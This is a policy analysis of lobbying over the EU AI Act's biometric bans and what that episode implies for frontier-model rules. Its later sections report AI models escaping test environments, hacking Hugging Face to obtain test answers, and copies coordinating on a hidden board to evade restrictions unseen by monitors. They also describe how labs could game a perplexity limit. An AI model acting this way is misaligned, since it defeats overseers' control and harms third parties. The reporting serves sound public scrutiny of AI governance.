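Face searches on police phones are a harder problem. Since January 2022 officers have been able to photograph someone and search the national criminal records file for their face, according to Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*. Only specially authorised officers may consult the file, and misuse can bring a prison sentence and a fine of up to €300,000. Yet the police inspectorate reported in 2023 that officers often consulted the file during street identity checks. The number of face searches rose from 375,000 in 2019 to one million in 2024, according to an MP's question published by the Assemblée nationale. Many of these searches were surely lawful, but the number of unlawful ones is unknown.

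In April 2026 the interior minister said that such searches during identity checks were forbidden and that he had given instructions to end them. According to another question to the minister in the Assemblée nationale, Disclose reported three months later that officers were still running them every day. If the report is accurate, neither criminal penalties nor the minister's instructions stopped the searches.

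Defenders of the existing law are partly right that all this was already illegal, so officers might have ignored another ban too. Article 5 would not have covered the search of riot footage, because the search was not live. But the French case does show that outsiders needed a way to learn of a system before journalists did.

The adopted Act partly addresses this. Lawmakers did not trust existing law to restrain live identification by police, so they added requirements for registration, impact assessments and approval by a court or independent authority. However, police register in a part of the database that the public can't see, so journalists could not use it to uncover another case like BriefCam. For private operators, lawmakers largely accepted the associations' argument and relied on data protection law and the duties for high-risk systems instead of a ban.

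### Harmless products caught by accident

The trade associations' most effective argument was that Parliament had defined its bans so loosely that they would outlaw products nobody objected to. Some of their examples were sound. The Security Industry Association described a fire in an office building, where staff use recorded footage to work out who has escaped and who is still inside. Parliament's ban on identification from recordings had an exception only for the police, so it would have made this use illegal if the software matched faces against a list of employees.

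A sentence on emergencies would have solved the problem of the fire, but the associations asked governments to back the Council's whole version of Article 5, which contained no ban on reading emotions at work or on sorting people by race or religion. Their example of one harmless product did not justify leaving out bans on harmful ones.

They could fairly reply that lawmakers write exceptions only for products they know about. A company that risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover may well withdraw a lawful product if it is unsure about the wording.

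Lawmakers kept most of the bans, but exceptions and recitals leave room for drowsiness alarms, building access and tests for bias. Luca Bertuzzi, the journalist who followed the talks, mentioned software that keeps drivers awake when he described the emotion ban to Hendrix the day after the deal. Negotiators or the people reporting on the talks therefore evidently knew of this example.

### Companies that might leave

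In October 2023 the Security Industry Association warned that the bans could damage the single market if they made it harder for EU developers to compete. A month later France warned the other ambassadors that companies might relocate. Maggiore and colleagues report France's warning in a passage about the AI developer Mistral, and governments were arguing at the time over rules for general-purpose models, so France may not have been thinking mainly of cameras.

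Moving abroad would not help a vendor much. The bans apply to products sold or used in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. A company that moved from Paris to Texas still could not sell software that reads employees' emotions to a French employer. Parliament's proposed export ban would have given vendors a real reason to leave, but negotiators dropped it.

The argument is stronger for investment than for headquarters. A vendor may struggle to sell a product abroad if its own country's police can't use it, and may prefer to develop it near its customers. But the associations named no company that planned to leave, and live street surveillance is a small part of the business of a vendor like IDEMIA. Article 2 of the Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and most research and testing before a product goes on sale, which removes much of the concern about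 research.

### What moved the lawmakers

Lawmakers explained the police exceptions by pointing to serious crime and safeguards. In October 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, was still calling for "a hard ban" on face recognition in public places, according to Biometric Update. He supported the governments' package for at least part of the final trilogue, while his fellow rapporteur Brando Benifei opposed it. At their press conference after the deal, MEPs stressed that police would need a national law and could use the technology only where strictly necessary, Bertuzzi told Hendrix. In recital 33, lawmakers justify the exceptions on the grounds that a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. Competitiveness does not appear in the recital or the MEPs' remarks as a reason for letting the police use live identification.

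Such explanations are what politicians wanted the public to hear, and officials finished the recitals after the deal. Accounts from inside the talks also describe time pressure. According to Maggiore and colleagues, the Spanish presidency was eager to finish before the 2024 European elections, in which it expected the far right to gain, and before Hungary took over the presidency. An official recalled that the negotiators were exhausted by the time they reached the bans. This pressure probably did more than any new argument about face recognition to make MEPs settle that week.

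The argument about harmless products most clearly shaped the wording. The recital on tired pilots and drivers is hard to explain except as a response to it. The argument about grave cases also shaped the wording, since the exceptions for missing people and terrorist attacks are the Commission's own version of it. It also gave governments political cover, because they could defend police face recognition in public with the example of an abducted child while several of them asked in closed meetings for much wider exceptions.

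La Quadrature du Net's *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* accuses the French government of a "double game". The group says the sports minister assured parliament that the government did not want a biometric identification system, then or in the future, while French diplomats were pressing for police exemptions in Brussels. The minister was defending the law on cameras at the Paris Olympics, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory, but they show that the French public and the ambassadors were hearing different things.

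Little or no wording in Article 5 seems to come from the other three arguments, though they may have helped governments hold positions they already had. Industry support could also be a handicap. Bertuzzi said lobbying by the biggest technology companies tended to unite politicians against them, though he was not talking about biometric vendors.

### The main demands and what became of them

The table compares the demands with the adopted law. Nobody is known to have credited a vendor with any match between the two, even counting reporters who had seen internal documents. In most matches, the governments already held the position or the Commission's draft already had the wording. The clearest exception is the export ban.

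| Demand | Who made it | Match with the adopted law | Attributed change | Did governments already hold the position? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep police exceptions for live identification | Eurosmart, November 2022 | Yes, with fewer crimes and more conditions | No | Yes |
| Leave private operators out of the live ban | Security Industry Association, October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Define remote identification by purpose, not capability | Eurosmart, November 2022 | Yes | No | Unknown, but the Commission's draft did so |
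| Cap watchlists in the software and let the Commission check each system | Eurosmart, November 2022 | No | No | No sign of it |
| Widen the definition of verification | Eurosmart, September 2023 | Not in Article 3, but largely through recital 17 | No | Unknown |
| Remove Parliament's limits on searching recorded footage | Eurosmart, September 2023 | Partly, since most searches for known suspects need approval | No | Yes |
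| Allow systems that detect drowsy drivers | CCIA, September 2023, then other associations | Yes | No | Some wanted a narrower ban in general |
| Drop the bar on exports | Eurosmart, September 2023 | Yes | No | Unknown, since their position predates the proposed bar |
| Loosen the rules for police, including on publishing the AI they use | Police working group on AI, 2022 | Largely | Yes, by staff of the EU Innovation Hub | Partly, since some changes came before its paper |
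| Exclude national security | France, November 2022 | Yes | Yes, by Maggiore and colleagues | Yes, since November 2021 |
| Keep emotion recognition legal for police | The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia, November 2023 | Yes | Yes, by Maggiore and colleagues, to France and other governments | They were governments |
| Ban live identification without exceptions | 53 organisations, May 2022 | No, though Parliament's text matched | No | No |
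| Ban sexual deepfakes | Spain, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, by Spain itself, though others also claim credit | France, Ireland and Slovenia soon agreed |
| Exempt image generators with effective safeguards | Meta, March 2026 | Largely | No | No, but Parliament's committees did |

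## What the episode implies for rules on frontier AI models

Negotiators at the final trilogue of December 2023 also agreed rules for general-purpose AI models, or foundation models, which had taken up most of the first session. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. Governments, companies and MEPs fought over the bans and the model rules in the same weeks, sometimes with the same arguments, so the lessons of the bans may also hold for frontier models.

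### The duties and the fight over them

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a loss of human control. They must test and secure these models and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

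The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules on frontier AI models. In December 2022 the governments left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems. Half a year after ChatGPT's launch, Parliament voted for binding duties on all foundation models. On 10 November 2023, French, German and Italian officials rejected a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. About a week later the three governments proposed in a joint paper that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, which is also what Eurosmart and the Security Industry Association said about face recognition.

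| | Biometric bans | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that lobbied | Mainly through trade associations such as Eurosmart | Google and Microsoft, and later the French developer Mistral |
| Governments that wanted lighter rules | Many, mostly for the sake of their police | France, Germany and Italy, mostly for the sake of their AI industries |
| Main request in late 2023 | Keep the Council's shorter list of bans | Replace binding duties with codes of conduct |
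| Result | Twice as many bans, with exceptions for the police | Binding duties in two tiers, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
| Does a witness credit a company? | No | Yes, Luca Bertuzzi says Mistral helped to shape France's position |

The evidence of company influence is therefore stronger for general-purpose models than for any of the biometric bans. The timing also fits, since Mistral was founded in the spring of 2023 and France took its hardest line that autumn. But France also had its own reasons to want a national champion in AI, and American companies were asking for lighter duties before Mistral existed.

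The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The duties stayed binding and carry fines, but developers of open-source models in the lower tier are exempt from some of the paperwork. At the time, the threshold for the upper tier probably covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, and none of Mistral's models.

Much of the detail was left to the code of practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 with nearly 1,000 participants. The chairs also held separate workshops with the developers, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the top models had to address. The final code names four risks, including chemical and biological weapons but not discrimination, and leaves developers to identify any others. That change suits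 developers, but this doesn't show that they caused it. Signing the code is voluntary. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused.

### Scope can matter more than the list of duties

The police won much of their freedom through words that decide when a ban applies, such as "remote" and "real-time", and governments won even more through the exclusion of national security. The equivalent for frontier models may be Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Both the governments and Parliament had included a research exemption in their positions, and it caused little controversy, presumably because everyone was thinking of harmless laboratory work.

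In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to its own test. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that several copies of the model had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, where they posted ways of getting around the restrictions. OpenAI found the board and reset it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring missed all this, and the company noticed about two months later because of an unrelated outage. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests.

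Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. The exemption covers the stage at which developers run their most demanding tests, so he considers the gap structural. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, similarly called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

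The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers must deal with systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. An anonymous Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews that the AI Office will not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

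The Commission's best textual argument is probably Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. That word would mean little if nothing before release counted. The two articles fit together if the duty covers how a company developed any model that it later sells. On this reading, OpenAI would have to account for the escape if it released the model, but perhaps not if it never did. That would be odd, because a company could avoid responsibility by not releasing the model that caused the damage. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues separately that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally. That argument is more useful for agents that do a company's everyday work than for one that escapes during a test.

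The Commission may soon have to defend its position. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers to its requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

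This lesson holds up well, but a dispute over a rule's scope is not always a sign that someone influenced the rule earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic can benefit from the research exemption without having lobbied for it, since lawmakers in 2023 didn't foresee test models attacking other companies.

Enforcement also matters, even where the scope is clear. OpenAI's models were involved in another escape, in May 2026, when they interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Soares reports that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on it. The AI Office could not impose fines then. When it gained that power in August, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

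### Governments that buy the product

European interior ministries wanted face recognition for their police, and their governments argued for wide exceptions, which suggests that a government may regulate a product weakly when it is also a customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks like a counterexample, because the vendor asked for limits and the customer refused them.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith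 Freehills Kramer. A month before the ruling, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government here was unwilling to limit itself, rather than weak towards its supplier, and this also better describes what happened in Brussels. The same governments that wanted police exceptions accepted a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and raised the fines for breaking Article 5. They resisted where the rules would have bound their own police and intelligence services. The lesson should therefore be a narrow one, that a state that buys a technology may regulate other customers strictly and still fail to regulate itself.

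The Pentagon case shows that a vendor and its state customer do not always want the same thing. Anthropic risked losing business by insisting on its conditions. No European biometric vendor is known to have done this with a police force, though Eurosmart's proposed cap on watchlists would have built a limit on police into the product.

However, a vendor's conditions are a poor substitute for a law, because the vendor can drop them and the customer can look for another vendor. EU law would not have helped Anthropic much either, since the Act excludes military and national security uses. This exclusion may matter more for frontier models than for cameras. A police force that buys a camera system for a railway station has a fairly definite use in mind, whereas an army could use one general model for translation, logistics and choosing targets.

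### Who is in the room

The bans give reasonable support to the idea that closed, late negotiations favour those already taking part. Governments presented a complete package during the final trilogue, and campaigners could not respond to wording they had not seen. On foundation models, France, Germany and Italy changed the subject of the talks with four weeks to go, which only participants with a vote could have done so late. Mistral was not a participant but had access to a government that was.

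Still, taking part in the negotiations did not guarantee that governments would get their way. Parliament's negotiators kept the duties binding despite pressure from the EU's three largest economies. The late timing may have helped Parliament as much as it helped the governments, because the Spanish presidency badly wanted a deal and could not get one without Parliament.

The code of practice is a useful check because its drafting was more open and less hurried than a trilogue. Hundreds of organisations could comment on successive drafts, but only the developers could refuse to sign. A code that the main developers rejected would have been nearly worthless, so the chairs had a reason to listen to them whatever the format of the meetings. Openness therefore reduces the advantage of having access to the negotiations, but it can't remove the advantage developers have when a code depends on their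 signatures.

Talks on slowing down AI development could combine the two problems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and von der Leyen said she would bring the leading labs together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Soares reports that a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. If the labs agree the limits among themselves and legislators then adopt them, the labs will have made the important choices before campaigners, smaller developers or most governments see a text.

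The Commission can consult its Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts advise the AI Office. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control. The panel can advise on what a limit should measure, but it does not decide.

### Yardsticks made by the firms

Eurosmart offered four safeguards for police face recognition in 2022 and had dropped them ten months later. Frontier AI developers are now making offers that go further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, whereas the biometric associations never asked for anything similar.

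OpenAI made the most specific offer. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after meeting a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

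Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For every token (a word or part of a word) the model gives a probability to each possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 2. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

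OpenAI published results for 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A measure that shows such a change early is useful for deciding when to slow down. But the test set is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement and other labs cannot run their models on it.

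On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that the proposed measure misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Two days earlier, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) had also argued that labs could game the measure, noting that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z.

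Suppose a developer trains a model to treat one character as almost impossible, and that character makes up 1% of the test text. If the model gives it a probability of one in six million each time, −ln(*p*) is about 15.6 for those tokens, and the average rises by about 0.15. At the recent pace, that is a year's progress, so the model would seem a year behind its real ability, while users would notice only that it avoided one character. An inspector who looked at the individual predictions would find this trick quickly, but a less crude one might be harder to spot.

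Larsen and his co-authors still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other proposals. Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing labs and the neglect of progress after pretraining. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing figures that help its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so "at a real cost to itself".

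Suspicion of self-proposed safeguards is therefore only partly justified here. Within two weeks, a rival and several outside researchers had criticised OpenAI's yardstick in detail, which is more scrutiny than Eurosmart's four conditions are known to have received. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which yardstick is chosen. A limit on pretraining least restricts the company that gains most from the later stages of training, and outsiders don't know which company that is.

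The more useful question is whether a company still supports its own proposal once a legislator wants to make it compulsory. Eurosmart stopped mentioning its proposal after Parliament voted. OpenAI's record is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the policy ideas OpenAI published in April 2026 a real improvement and praised the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying efforts with Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports industry-friendly policies.

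Regulators could rely less on the firms by measuring perplexity themselves. The AI Office can demand access to frontier models, so it could test them on a secret text that no developer had trained on. This would make results comparable across labs and some kinds of cheating harder. It would not cover reinforcement learning, which needs other tests.

### Where the comparison fails

Most of Article 5 bans uses, and a ban on a use works best when someone has chosen that use, as when a police commander decides to scan a crowd or an employer buys software to read employees' moods. Frontier models have no fixed purpose. An employer could ask an ordinary chatbot to judge the mood of staff in a video, and the ban would apply to the employer but give the developer little guidance on how to build the model.

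As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI asked a model to break into Hugging Face, so there would have been no user to punish under a ban on hacking with AI. The danger came from what the model could do and how OpenAI had confined it, so a rule against such incidents has to apply to the developer before release. That is a different kind of law from Article 5, which is why the research exemption matters much more for frontier models than for face recognition.

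Eurosmart warned that a law covering every product "capable of" identifying people would catch ordinary phones, and lawmakers kept a test based on purpose. For general-purpose models, they did nearly the opposite. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is a rough stand-in for capability, and a developer cannot avoid it by describing its model as a writing aid. But the threshold goes out of date. It once covered one or two models, and dozens have probably passed it by now.

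The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes comes closest to bridging the two approaches. It makes developers responsible for what a general model foreseeably produces, whatever they meant it for, unless they have adequate safeguards. It works because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output in a sentence. They can't yet describe a model that is starting to escape human control so simply, and an inspector would have to recognise the signs before the harm was done.
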